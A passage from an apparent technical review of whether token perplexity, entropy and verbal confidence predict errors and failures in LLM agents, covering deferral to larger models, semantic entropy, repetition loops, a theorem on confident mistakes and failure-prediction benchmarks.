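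Piatrashyn and colleagues used 100 practice runs of the small model alone to choose a threshold that would have sent an average of five steps per run to the larger model. In the main test of 400 tasks, the average with GPT-5.2 was 3.6, partly because each intervention changes the rest of the run. The control sent steps to the larger model at random. The table gives success rates with Qwen3-80B as the small model.

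| Who chooses the actions | Larger model is GPT-5.2 | Larger model is Qwen3-480B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Larger model at random steps | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| Larger model at high-perplexity steps | 80.8% | 79.0% |
| Larger model only | 78.3% | 79.3% |

Deferring about 15% of steps to GPT-5.2 matched the success rate of using it throughout and cost about $16 instead of $45. Random deferral produced 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained with GPT-5.2, and 7.7 of the 10.7 gained with Qwen3-480B. Using perplexity to choose the steps added the other 3.8 and 3.0 points, each within about one and a half standard errors of zero.

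Piatrashyn and colleagues report that uncertainty-based deferral outperformed random deferral for every pair of models they tested, which makes a real advantage more likely. But in some of those comparisons, the two methods called the larger model different numbers of times. When Llama-3.3-70B was the small model, random deferral made about a fifth fewer calls. On MiniGrid, where an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, random deferral made more calls. Deferral to GPT-5.2 by perplexity succeeded 95.0% of the time with 697 calls, while random deferral succeeded 93.0% of the time with 892. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded 99.0% of the time.

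The timing of uncertainty in ALFWorld was nearly the opposite of that in *ParallelMuse*. Deferral became more frequent late in the run, even relative to the number of runs that reached each step. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this to the small model becoming more uncertain as it gets deeper into an unsuccessful run. Easy tasks also finish early, so the runs that reach step 40 are mostly the hard ones. In MiniGrid, deferrals peaked both early and late. Agents' uncertainty therefore doesn't always peak early. When it peaks late, deferral is less useful because the larger model may take over only after the run has gone wrong.

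The best steps to defer are those where the small model is wrong and the larger one is right, which isn't quite the same as those where the small model is uncertain. Farzaneh and Simeone compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one on 1,300 arithmetic problems. Both models were right on 1,026 problems, both were wrong on 54, only the larger was right on 147, and only the smaller was right on 73. The larger model alone is therefore 90.2% accurate. Perfect deferral would be 95.8% accurate, because it would keep the 73 answers that only the smaller model gets right.

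These problems take one step each, so it's easy to calculate how random deferral would have performed. When the small model reasoned to the end, the system used perplexity to defer 8.2% of problems to the larger model and reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with an expected 85.6% for random deferral at the same rate. When the system stopped the reasoning early, it deferred 25.5% and reached 89.0%, compared with an expected 86.6%. Perplexity seems to have been more useful before the small model had reasoned its way to an answer.

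The results were less encouraging on Python problems. With full reasoning, the system deferred 78.6% of problems and solved 77.9%, slightly below the 79.1% expected from random deferral. Stopping early cut the small model's reasoning by about 64%, but the combined system then solved 71.4%, no better than the 71.9% the small model solved alone with full reasoning.

Farzaneh and Simeone chose thresholds that passed statistical tests on practice tasks. This guarantees with 90% confidence that the system will meet a chosen minimum success rate and stay within a limit on deferrals. The guarantee covers average performance on similar tasks. It doesn't mean that the perplexity of a particular action reliably shows whether that action is correct.

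### Uncertainty signals in training

Developers also use uncertainty to train agents. *T²PO*, by Wang and colleagues, stops a model's reasoning when a combined measure of entropy and confidence levels off, and regenerates a step if its average on that measure is too close to the previous step's. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 81.6% success on WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 73.8% using GiGPO, an existing training method. But a version that stopped reasoning early without regenerating steps reached only 63.7%, so cutting off reasoning may do harm by itself. *AEM*, by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), uses the average entropy of each response to adjust how strongly the model learns from it, giving more weight to low-entropy responses whether they led to success or failure. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success on ALFWorld from 68.0% to 76.8%,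 and a 32-billion-parameter coding agent's score on SWE-Bench Verified from 42.3% to 43.7%. Entropy doesn't have to indicate whether a response was good here, because the reward at the end of the run does.

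## Uncertainty about wording, about actions and about correctness

The case for using perplexity to judge an agent rests on three claims:

1. Token probabilities show how unsure the model is about what to write.
2. Uncertainty about what to write tracks uncertainty about what to do.
3. Uncertainty about what to do tracks the chance of being wrong.

The first claim is true almost by definition, provided the software samples from the same probabilities it saves. The other two could be false, though they only need to hold on average. Oh and colleagues similarly require that, under any measure of an agent's uncertainty, runs that earn a higher reward have lower expected uncertainty.

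Some uses of perplexity don't depend on all three claims. Branching from an uncertain step produces varied continuations as long as the agent is unsure what to do, whether or not it is likely to be wrong. An operator who stops a run because its perplexity is high also relies on the third claim, that high perplexity means the agent is more likely to be wrong.

### Several wordings for one action

A model's output can be uncertain in wording without being uncertain in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France. It answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94 nats, but the first two are the same answer. Adding their probabilities gives 0.9 for Paris, and the entropy drops to 0.33 nats.

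They call this second quantity semantic entropy. If p(c) is the total probability of all the strings that share meaning c, it is:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The same calculation works for search queries. Suppose the agent looking for the headmaster could write any of these four (the probabilities are invented):

| Query | Probability | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| headmaster turned ambassador 1970s | 0.35 | Find the ambassador |
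| former headmaster appointed ambassador 1970s | 0.30 | Find the ambassador |
| ambassador 1970s previously school headmaster | 0.25 | Find the ambassador |
| Nobel laureate secondary school headmaster | 0.10 | Find the laureate's school |

The entropy over the queries is 1.31 nats. Three of the four are paraphrases of each other, so the semantic entropy is only 0.33 nats, and the agent has a 90% probability of looking for the ambassador. If the four queries had four different aims, the semantic entropy would also be 1.31 nats. With one token per word, the first query has a perplexity of 1.30 in both cases, so perplexity doesn't distinguish them.

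To estimate semantic entropy, the software samples several outputs and groups those that mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in one group if a small language model, trained to recognize implication, judged that each implied the other. They also gave the model the question, because "Paris" on its own doesn't imply that Paris is the capital of France. The model's judgments were 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another, measured against 300 answers that the researchers labeled by hand.

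The paper's printed estimator averages −log p(c) over the groups. With one term per distinct group, it would give 1.20 nats for the Paris example. Averaging over the samples, so that a group counts once for each time the model produced it, gives the correct value of 0.33 nats.

The main drawback of sampling is the computation it requires. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough for a question. An agent that takes 31.6 steps, the BrowseComp average in *Last Step Matters*, would need 316 samples at ten per step. Sampling only the query would require less computation, but the reasoning before it has often already fixed the query's wording, so a fair test has to regenerate the reasoning too. Oh and colleagues consider such methods infeasible for long runs. Lin and colleagues mention a less demanding option, small classifiers that predict semantic entropy from a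 single pass through the model, but these require access to the model's internal activations.

It is also hard to tell when two actions are equivalent. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries can return the same result, while the same call can return different results if the database has changed. For browsing actions, equivalence depends on what the agent is trying to do. Even the three paraphrases above might bring up different pages in a search engine, and only one of those might name Bartels. A model that classifies whether one sentence implies another can't detect this difference in results.

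Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by computing entropy over their agent's 17 possible next actions. This removes the effects of wording, formatting and copied text, but it also removes most of the uncertainty. After a correct tool response, the median entropy was about 0.005 nats, out of a maximum of 2.83. The measure also ignores an action's arguments, so looking up the right order and looking up the wrong one count as the same action. For a web agent that can only search, open a page or answer, nearly everything that matters is in the arguments.

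Another option is to let the agent finish several runs and group the final answers, as *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) does for a web-search agent. Final answers are much easier to compare than actions. But disagreement among them could come from an ambiguous question, weak evidence or search results that happened to differ.

Plain perplexity has a reasonable defense here, because *ParallelMuse* depends only on the order of the scores. As with formatting tokens, wording that is about equally free at every step would raise all the scores without changing their order. This defense fails if some steps call for less predictable text than others.

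### Text that is harder to predict

Perplexity on code varies with the programming language. Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, measured the perplexity of 18 models on 2,254 source files from GitHub, 161 for each of 14 languages. Raw perplexities aren't comparable across models, so they ranked the languages within each model. Shell, the language of command-line scripts, had the highest perplexity for all 18 models. Java, Go, C# and PHP tended to have the lowest.

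The amount of training data in a language doesn't clearly explain its rank. Across the 14 languages, the rank correlation between a language's share of the projects used to train LLaMA and its median perplexity was −0.44. This wasn't statistically significant, but 14 languages are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Comments raised the perplexity of a typical file by less than 1% for every model and hardly changed the ranking.

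A coding agent may run a shell command in one step and edit a Java file in the next. If its own code follows the same pattern, its shell commands will tend to have higher perplexity than its Java edits, even when it is equally sure of both. Kotti and colleagues suggest that developers could review confident code suggestions more lightly. With one perplexity threshold for all languages, that policy would send more Shell than Java to careful review, regardless of quality.

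The study measured how well models predict existing files, so the gap could be larger or smaller in code that a model writes itself. Shell code may also be riskier, in which case its high perplexity would partly reflect that risk. Comparing each step with others in the same language would remove the average difference in perplexity between languages, including any part that reflects a real difference in risk.

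### Uncertain choices that carry no risk

Even a perfect measure of uncertainty about actions could be a poor guide to correctness. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose either of two search tools and succeeds 90% of the time with each. The entropy of the choice is 0.69 nats, but the choice doesn't affect the chance of success.

*EGSS* (2026) measured entropy over the choice of tool in software-engineering runs and found it low at most steps, such as reading or editing a file. A few steps had much higher entropy, including choices among tools with similar functions. *EGSS* treats these steps as important decisions that deserve extra computation, but the extra computation doesn't help if the tools are interchangeable.

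*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that correctness is a property of a whole line of reasoning, whereas token entropy is measured at one position at a time. Token entropy can stay high when a model spreads probability over several words that are locally plausible but all lead to an invalid conclusion.

High entropy can even accompany useful behavior. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and found, as in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, that entropy was higher at words that connect parts of an argument. It was also higher in sentences where the model checked its work and, after further training, in sentences unlike those the original model tended to write. A check may well be a sign that the problem is hard, so high entropy could still predict failure across problems, but it would be a mistake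 to treat the check as the faulty step.

*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in how much an agent's actions vary across repeated runs. An agent whose actions vary may be exploring productively or failing to settle on anything. One that always acts the same way may suit a stable task or be too rigid to adapt when conditions change.

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, its uncertainty about the answer does indicate how likely it is to be wrong. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that large models are roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions with suitable prompts. But multiple choice is an unusually favorable case, because each option can be a single letter, choosing the letter is the whole action, and the letter is either right or wrong. A search query can be worded in many ways, and whether it was a good one depends on what the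 agent finds and does afterward.

### Fluent loops

An agent that keeps repeating itself can have very low perplexity while making no progress. In the earlier example, the query "headmaster turned ambassador 1970s" had a perplexity of 2.24. If the agent repeated the query after the search failed, copying each token from its context with a probability of 0.97, the perplexity would be 1.03.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, call this "false confidence" and add other signals to surprisal to detect it. Their repetition score compares each of the agent's turns with its recent ones:

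repetition = max over recent turns of (similarity in meaning × overlap in words)

The overlap is the number of content words two turns share, divided by the number that appear in either. Multiplying the overlap by the similarity in meaning separates a loop from a legitimate series of similar requests. An exact repeat scores 1. "Population of Ghana" and "population of Kenya" might have a similarity in meaning of 0.9, but they share only one of three content words, so they would score 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3.

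*TRACER* also measures how much a tool's response differs in meaning from the call that produced it, and how much a user's reply differs from the agent's message. The risk of a step is the largest of the weighted signals, so low surprisal can't cancel out a high repetition score. The score for the whole run combines the risk of its riskiest step with the average risk of its riskiest few steps.

This score predicted failure better than entropy did in all nine combinations of model and customer-service domain. However, the main ablation compares signals from the agent with signals from the user, so it doesn't show how much the repetition score contributed. Repetition isn't always bad. A programmer who runs the same test before and after a fix would get a score of 1 for the second run. The surprisal part ignores numbers, so it could miss an incorrect order number or date.

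Coding agents show the same problem. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that low-entropy steps were more prone to repeated tool calls, excessive exploration and faulty commands. The paper's training method, HERO, therefore penalizes the steps with the lowest entropy, up to a fifth of the total. HERO raised the average share of software issues solved by three Qwen3.5 models from 37.4% to 42.2% and used 39.8% fewer tokens than ordinary GRPO training. It also rewards runs for using fewer tokens than others with the same outcome, so these results don't isolate the effect of the entropy penalty.

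Deferral by perplexity would tend to miss a looping agent, because each repeated action has low perplexity. Branching at high-perplexity steps is less vulnerable. If the uncertain step came before the loop began, a new run from that step might avoid the loop.

### A theorem about confident mistakes

Under certain conditions, a model that is confidently right on some long inputs must be wrong on others with almost no effect on perplexity. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved this for a simple copying task. The model reads a string of bits and a stop symbol, then has to reproduce the string. The theorem makes four assumptions:

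- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, with "compact" position embeddings. Most common ways of encoding a token's position satisfy this condition.
- It always writes the more likely bit (greedy decoding).
- None of its probabilities falls below some small positive floor.
- There is an infinite bitstring α such that the model correctly copies the first N bits for every N, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than 1/2.

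Then for any margin ε > 0 and every sufficiently large N, there is a string β of N bits that the model copies wrongly, even though

log-perplexity of the correct copy of β < −log(1 − γ) + ε

If the model is certain of every bit of α, so that γ = 0, the perplexity of the correct copies it fails to produce approaches 1 as N grows.

The proof uses an earlier continuity result by Pasten and colleagues for such Transformers. If two inputs have the same length and last symbol, and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, the model's next-token predictions are almost identical. Let β be the first N bits of α with one bit flipped. For large N, one bit is a tiny fraction of the input, so the model still gives the highest probability to the bits of α at every position. It therefore writes α, which is wrong in exactly one place.

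The correct copy of β differs from α only at the flipped bit. The model gives that bit a low probability, but the floor limits its surprisal, so a large enough N makes its contribution to the average as small as desired. The remaining bits have nearly the same probabilities as before. Suppose N is 1,000 and the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.01 and every other bit 0.99. The correct copy then has a perplexity of 1.015, compared with 1.010 for a string the model copies perfectly, with 0.99 on every bit.

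Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small Transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, comparing a string of zeros with one that ended in a single 1. As the strings grew longer, the perplexities of the two correct copies converged, while the chance of correctly copying the string ending in 1 fell sharply. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to the string.

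The theorem is about the perplexity of the correct copy, which the model did not write. An agent's perplexity is computed from its own text, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But the proof also shows that when the model reads β and writes α, it assigns every bit it writes, including the wrong one, a probability close to 1 − γ or higher. In the numerical example, the perplexity of its output is about 1.010, the same as for a perfect copy. The maximum surprisal doesn't reveal the mistake either, because no token has an unusually high surprisal.

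This shows that confident mistakes exist, but not how common they are. Most wrong outputs could still have higher perplexity than most right ones. The theorem also concerns long copied strings rather than five-word queries, and its simplest version requires greedy decoding. If the software samples instead, the chance that the model writes anything other than α is at most N(γ + ε), where ε is now the continuity error. For 1,000 bits, γ + ε must be well below 0.001 for this bound to be useful.

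A simpler model from the same paper shows what is lost when perplexity has no correct answers to refer to. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ, and is right a fraction a of the time. Scored on the correct answers:

log-perplexity = −a log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) log γ

The log-perplexity of the model's own answers is −log(1 − γ), where 1 − γ is the model's confidence, so it does not depend on accuracy. A model with 90% confidence has a perplexity of 1.11 on its own answers whether it is right 90% or 50% of the time. Its perplexity on the correct answers is 1.38 at 90% accuracy and 3.33 at 50%.

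Perplexity can mislead even when correct answers are available. Veličković and colleagues trained a model to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits has an odd number of ones, and saved copies of it throughout training. On new strings of similar length, copies with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. The test compares versions of a model, not steps of an agent, but it suggests that perplexity may also mislead when an agent's tasks differ from those in training.

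### Uncertainty that more information can remove

An agent that is unsure also needs to know whether finding out more would help. The usual terms are epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and is reducible, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity and is not. Lin and colleagues give the standard way to separate them, which requires many models that are all plausible given the training data:

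entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + disagreement between models

The first term on the right is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. Suppose there are two such models and two possible answers. If both models assign probability 0.5 to each answer, the total is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one model assigns probability 1 to the first answer and the other assigns probability 1 to the second, the total is again 0.69 nats, but all of it is epistemic.

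An agent normally runs on one model. The epistemic term measures disagreement between models, so with only one model it is zero, and the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric even when the model lacks a fact. Semantic entropy doesn't solve this. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that, for a single model, semantic entropy is exactly the aleatoric term computed over meanings.

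Whether an agent can reduce its uncertainty also depends on what it can do next. A user who asks for a flight to Portland may mean Oregon or Maine, and the agent can settle this by asking the user but not by searching. Lin and colleagues note that an agent can sometimes reduce the noise from an unreliable tool by repeating the query, which blurs the usual distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. In each of the following cases, the agent is split evenly between two options, and the perplexity of the deciding token is 2.

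| What the agent is choosing between | What would settle it | Chance that the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of one query | Nothing needs settling | 0% |
| Two equally good tools | Nothing needs settling | 0% |
| Two names for the headmaster, one of them right | A search | 50% |
| Two cities called Portland | A question to the user | 50% |
| Heads or tails on a future coin toss | Nothing available in advance | 50% |

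*TRACER* claims to separate the two kinds of uncertainty within surprisal. Tayebati and colleagues split expected surprisal into the entropy of the distribution that the text comes from, which they call aleatoric, and the mismatch between that distribution and the model's, which they call epistemic. This split makes sense for text from another source, but when an agent samples its own text at a temperature of 1, the two distributions are the same and the mismatch is always zero.

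The experiments in *TRACER* use a temperature of 0, so the agent always writes its most likely token. The text then comes from a distribution with no entropy, and all the surprisal counts as mismatch. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected surprisal is 0.67 nats of "aleatoric" uncertainty at a temperature of 1 and 0.51 nats of "epistemic" uncertainty at 0, even though the model's knowledge is the same.

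The probabilities of one output are not enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Researchers have trained several small add-ons to the same model to approximate a set of plausible models, then compared their predictions. Lin and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's internal activations can help distinguish questions nobody could answer from ones a larger model could. This would be particularly useful for deciding when to defer to a larger model, which may correctly name the headmaster but has no more information about which Portland the user meant.

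## Whether perplexity predicts that an agent will fail

*Last Step Matters* reports the largest test of whether perplexity predicts failure. Li and colleagues gave five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, 200 questions from BrowseComp, 289 from its Chinese counterpart and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted every question eight times, for a total of about 26,000 runs, and another language model judged the final answers. At every step, they recorded perplexity and three other scores based on token probabilities. They also asked the agent for its verbal confidence, a rating from 0 to 100 of how likely the step was to find useful information.

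The table shows how well the last step alone separates failed runs from successful ones, as an AUROC. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | Perplexity, BrowseComp | Perplexity, Chinese | Perplexity, HLE | Verbal confidence, BrowseComp | Verbal confidence, Chinese | Verbal confidence, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
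| GLM-4.7 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Perplexity averages 0.67. Verbal confidence did better in all 15 combinations, with an average of 0.85 reported by Li and colleagues. Perplexity worked best on BrowseComp for every model. It was weakest for the two largest models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, but five models that differ in many other ways are too few to show that size is the reason.

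These results provide little evidence about the two perplexities in *ParallelMuse*, because Li and colleagues don't report perplexity separately for each kind of token. In addition, the last step contains the agent's answer instead of a search, so its perplexity mostly reflects reasoning and answer text.

### From step scores to a score for the run

Li and colleagues tried six aggregation rules, which turn the scores of a run's steps into a single score. The table summarizes the AUROCs of perplexity over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

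| Aggregation rule | Average AUROC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Mean of last three steps | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Mean of last five steps | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Mean of all steps | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Highest step | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Lowest step | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

For DeepSeek-V3.2, mean perplexity over all steps tends to be higher in successful runs than in failed ones on all three benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.39, 0.27 and 0.35 for predicting failure. On the Chinese questions, which have the AUROC of 0.27, a successful run had a higher mean perplexity than a failed one 73% of the time. An operator who stopped the runs with the highest mean perplexity would mostly stop good ones. Reversing the score would improve predictions for DeepSeek but make them worse for GLM-4.7, whose AUROCs are all above 0.70 without the reversal.

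Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal. DeepSeek's failed runs may go on for longer and have later steps that are easy to predict, perhaps because the agent is rewording searches it has already made. Those steps would pull the mean down.

Run length could also account for much of the success of the highest-step rule. Suppose successful runs have 10 steps, failed runs have 30, and every step's perplexity comes from the same distribution whatever the outcome. If we compare one successful run with one failed run, the highest of the 40 values is in the failed run 75% of the time. The rule therefore has an AUROC of 0.75 even though no single step is informative, and the lowest-step rule has an AUROC of 0.25 for the same reason. The actual results fit this pattern, with the highest step above 0.5 in every combination and the lowest step below 0.5 in most.

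Failed research runs seem to be longer. One baseline in *ParallelMuse* takes the answer from whichever of eight runs on a question made the most tool calls. On BrowseComp, this answer was right less often than the average run for all four models. Its accuracy ranged from 17.0% to 41.0% depending on the model, compared with 23.2% to 51.0% for the average run.

Among the scores based on token probabilities, the highest entropy of any single token in the run had the best average, 0.70. This score is also a maximum, so it has the same problem with length. Li and colleagues don't report how well the number of steps alone predicts failure, which would be a useful baseline for all of these rules.

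### Halfway through a run

A warning at the last step comes too late to save any searches. To test earlier warnings, Li and colleagues took runs of at least 11 steps, divided each into tenths, and recomputed the AUROC at each point using only the steps up to that point. Halfway through, no score had an average AUROC above 0.60. At 90% of the way, every score's AUROC was still below 0.70, but at the end the AUROC for verbal confidence rose to 0.85.

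Classifiers trained on verbal confidence and all four token-probability scores did no better than verbal confidence alone at any point in the run. Using the lowest verbal confidence so far instead of the current value raised the figure at the halfway point from 0.60 to 0.62.

On average, 62% of runs failed. One threshold tested was a verbal confidence of 80 at the halfway point. If an operator stopped every run below it, 68% of the stopped runs would have failed anyway, and the operator would catch 62% of all failures. In 100 runs, that means stopping about 38 that would have failed and 18 that would have succeeded. Another tested threshold, 90 at the last step, would flag about 47 failures and 6 successes. Perplexity had a lower AUROC than verbal confidence at both points, so it would probably do worse.

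Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In the Bartels trajectory, the agent searched for the ambassador, switched to the Nobel Prize, then switched again to combine the clues. Its stated confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the four steps this took. A monitor that stops runs when confidence falls would have stopped this one just before the agent opened the right Wikipedia page.

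They detected switches with 24 text patterns for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". In a hand check of 200 runs, nearly everything the patterns flagged was a real switch, but the patterns missed about a quarter of the switches. Even so, the patterns found at least one switch in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run, compared with 69.7% and 4.7 for the Chinese questions and 36.9% and 1.3 for Humanity's Last Exam.

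The correlation between verbal confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 up to a run's last switch, and was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. Hard questions could cause both the switching and the weak correlation, so Li and colleagues grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how many of the eight runs succeeded.

| Successful runs out of eight | Runs with a switch | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after it |
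|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 95.0% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 3 to 5 | 86.4% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 6 to 8 | 64.1% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Confidence became more informative after the last switch in every group, so difficulty alone can't explain the pattern. But five steps after the last switch is also five steps nearer the end, where confidence is more informative anyway. A fairer test would compare steps equally far from the end, some with a switch still to come and some without. The explanation also fits Humanity's Last Exam poorly, because early prediction was poor there even though the patterns matched no switch in most runs.

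All this evidence concerns verbal confidence. Path switching would plausibly affect perplexity too, since a search the agent later abandons can be easy or hard to predict whether or not the agent eventually succeeds. Li and colleagues don't report perplexity before and after a switch.

### Terminal tasks and an outside monitor

Research agents mostly read, so they can easily change direction. An agent at a command line creates and edits files, and a bad early command can constrain everything that follows. Li and colleagues expected early confidence to be more informative for command-line agents and tested three models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table gives the AUROC of verbal confidence.

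| Model | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

On the research benchmarks, the same three models averaged between 0.58 and 0.60 at the halfway point. Path switching was also less common in terminal tasks, where 50.0% of runs included a switch and the average was 2.1 switches per run. That fits the explanation, but terminal tasks differ from web research in many other ways, and the comparison again does not include perplexity.

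An agent's behavior may give an earlier warning of failure than any of its own scores. Li and colleagues used a newer model, GLM-5.1, to read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs as they unfolded and judge the risk of failure from behavior such as repeated unsuccessful searches.

| Progress | Agent's verbal confidence | Outside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
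| 70% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The monitor was ahead until the last step. Part of its lead may come from measuring progress as a fraction of the run. At the halfway point, an agent has had 20 steps in which to repeat a failed search in a 40-step run, but only six in a 12-step run. If longer runs fail more often, the monitor benefits from this difference in length. An operator watching a live run can't use the difference in the same way, because they don't know when the run will end. The test also covers only one agent and one benchmark.

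For now, confidence scores are more reliable for deciding whether to retry after the agent has answered than for interrupting it midway. Li and colleagues compared a method that makes the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence drops below 80 with one that restarts the whole task if its final confidence is below 90 and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. With a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate for both models and on all three benchmarks.

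### Scoring only the agent's actions

Bouchard and Chauhan come closest to testing tool-call perplexity separately. They scored only the tokens of each action, either a tool call or a message to the user. Five models worked on 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and 278 τ²-bench tasks in customer service for an airline, a telecom company and a shop.

One of their scores is 1 divided by perplexity, so it ranks actions in exactly the reverse order of perplexity. The table shows the score's AUROC for predicting the outcome of a run, averaged over the five models. For the mean, they averaged 1 divided by perplexity, not perplexity itself.

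| Aggregation rule | BFCL | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Mean of all actions | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Least certain action | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Last action | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The uncertainty of the last action predicted failure no better than chance in all four domains, although the corresponding rule was the best one for research agents. The mean uncertainty across actions was moderately useful on BFCL but misleading in the airline domain. No rule worked well in every domain, even for a single model. With gpt-4o-mini, for example, the uncertainty of the least certain action had an AUROC of 0.72 in retail and 0.24 in telecom.

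Bouchard and Chauhan also tested raw sequence probability and an entropy score, which brings the total to 240 combinations of score, rule, model and domain. Of these, 91 fell below 0.5. Many of these could be noise, because the airline domain has only 50 tasks and in some combinations only 10 or 12 runs succeeded. Only 21 combinations, 15 of them in telecom, had 95% confidence intervals entirely below 0.5. If none of the scores carried information, about six of the 240 would do so by chance, so some of the reversals are probably real.

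The largest change was for Qwen3.5-9B in telecom, where switching from the mean to the first action lowered the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.23. That score was raw sequence probability, which falls as an action gets longer, so the change may partly reflect the length of the agent's messages. The AUROC for inverse perplexity varied nearly as much in the same case, from 0.21 to 0.60 across six rules.

More elaborate rules did no better. Bouchard and Chauhan tried weighting actions by how late they came or by how far the conversation had drifted from the original task, following an earlier method that gives some steps more weight than others. On the customer-service tasks, none of these versions averaged above 0.44, while the best simple rule, the raw probability of the last action, averaged 0.53.

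They compared the token scores with two alternatives: asking the model to assess its finished run, and running the agent three more times to see whether it took the same actions. The best score of each type for each model and domain averaged 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.71 for agreement between actions. This comparison favors token probabilities, because the best of a dozen scores, chosen after seeing the results, is more likely to have done well by chance than the better of two.

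### Learned combinations of token features

If no fixed rule works everywhere, a model could learn one from past runs. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method by Zhang and colleagues, does this using 48 statistics, including how confidence changes from step to step and how long the run and its steps were. A second version drops the statistics that contribute little.

Zhang and colleagues compared it with the average log-probability of the last step and of the whole run. The table covers three question sets: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

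| Score | AUROC, SimpleQA | AUROC, GPQA | AUROC, HLE | Calibration error, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Last step | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Whole run | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Learned, reduced version | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

Learning raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 over the best alternative, and the calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam fell almost to zero. Good calibration is easier to achieve than a higher AUROC, since a regression could be well calibrated by predicting the agent's usual success rate for every run.

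Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested the same method on agents that write shell commands, database queries and Python, using three coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the smallest model on Python, they converted average token probability into a predicted chance of success. These predictions were almost perfectly calibrated, with an error of 0.002, but were barely better than guessing at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.52.

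Across the nine combinations of model and task, average token probability had AUROCs from 0.45 to 0.70, with a mean of 0.55. The 48-statistic method ranged from 0.58 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.70. The pattern of log-probabilities over a run therefore contains much predictive information that a single average loses. However, the method also uses the number of steps, so some of the gain may come from run length.

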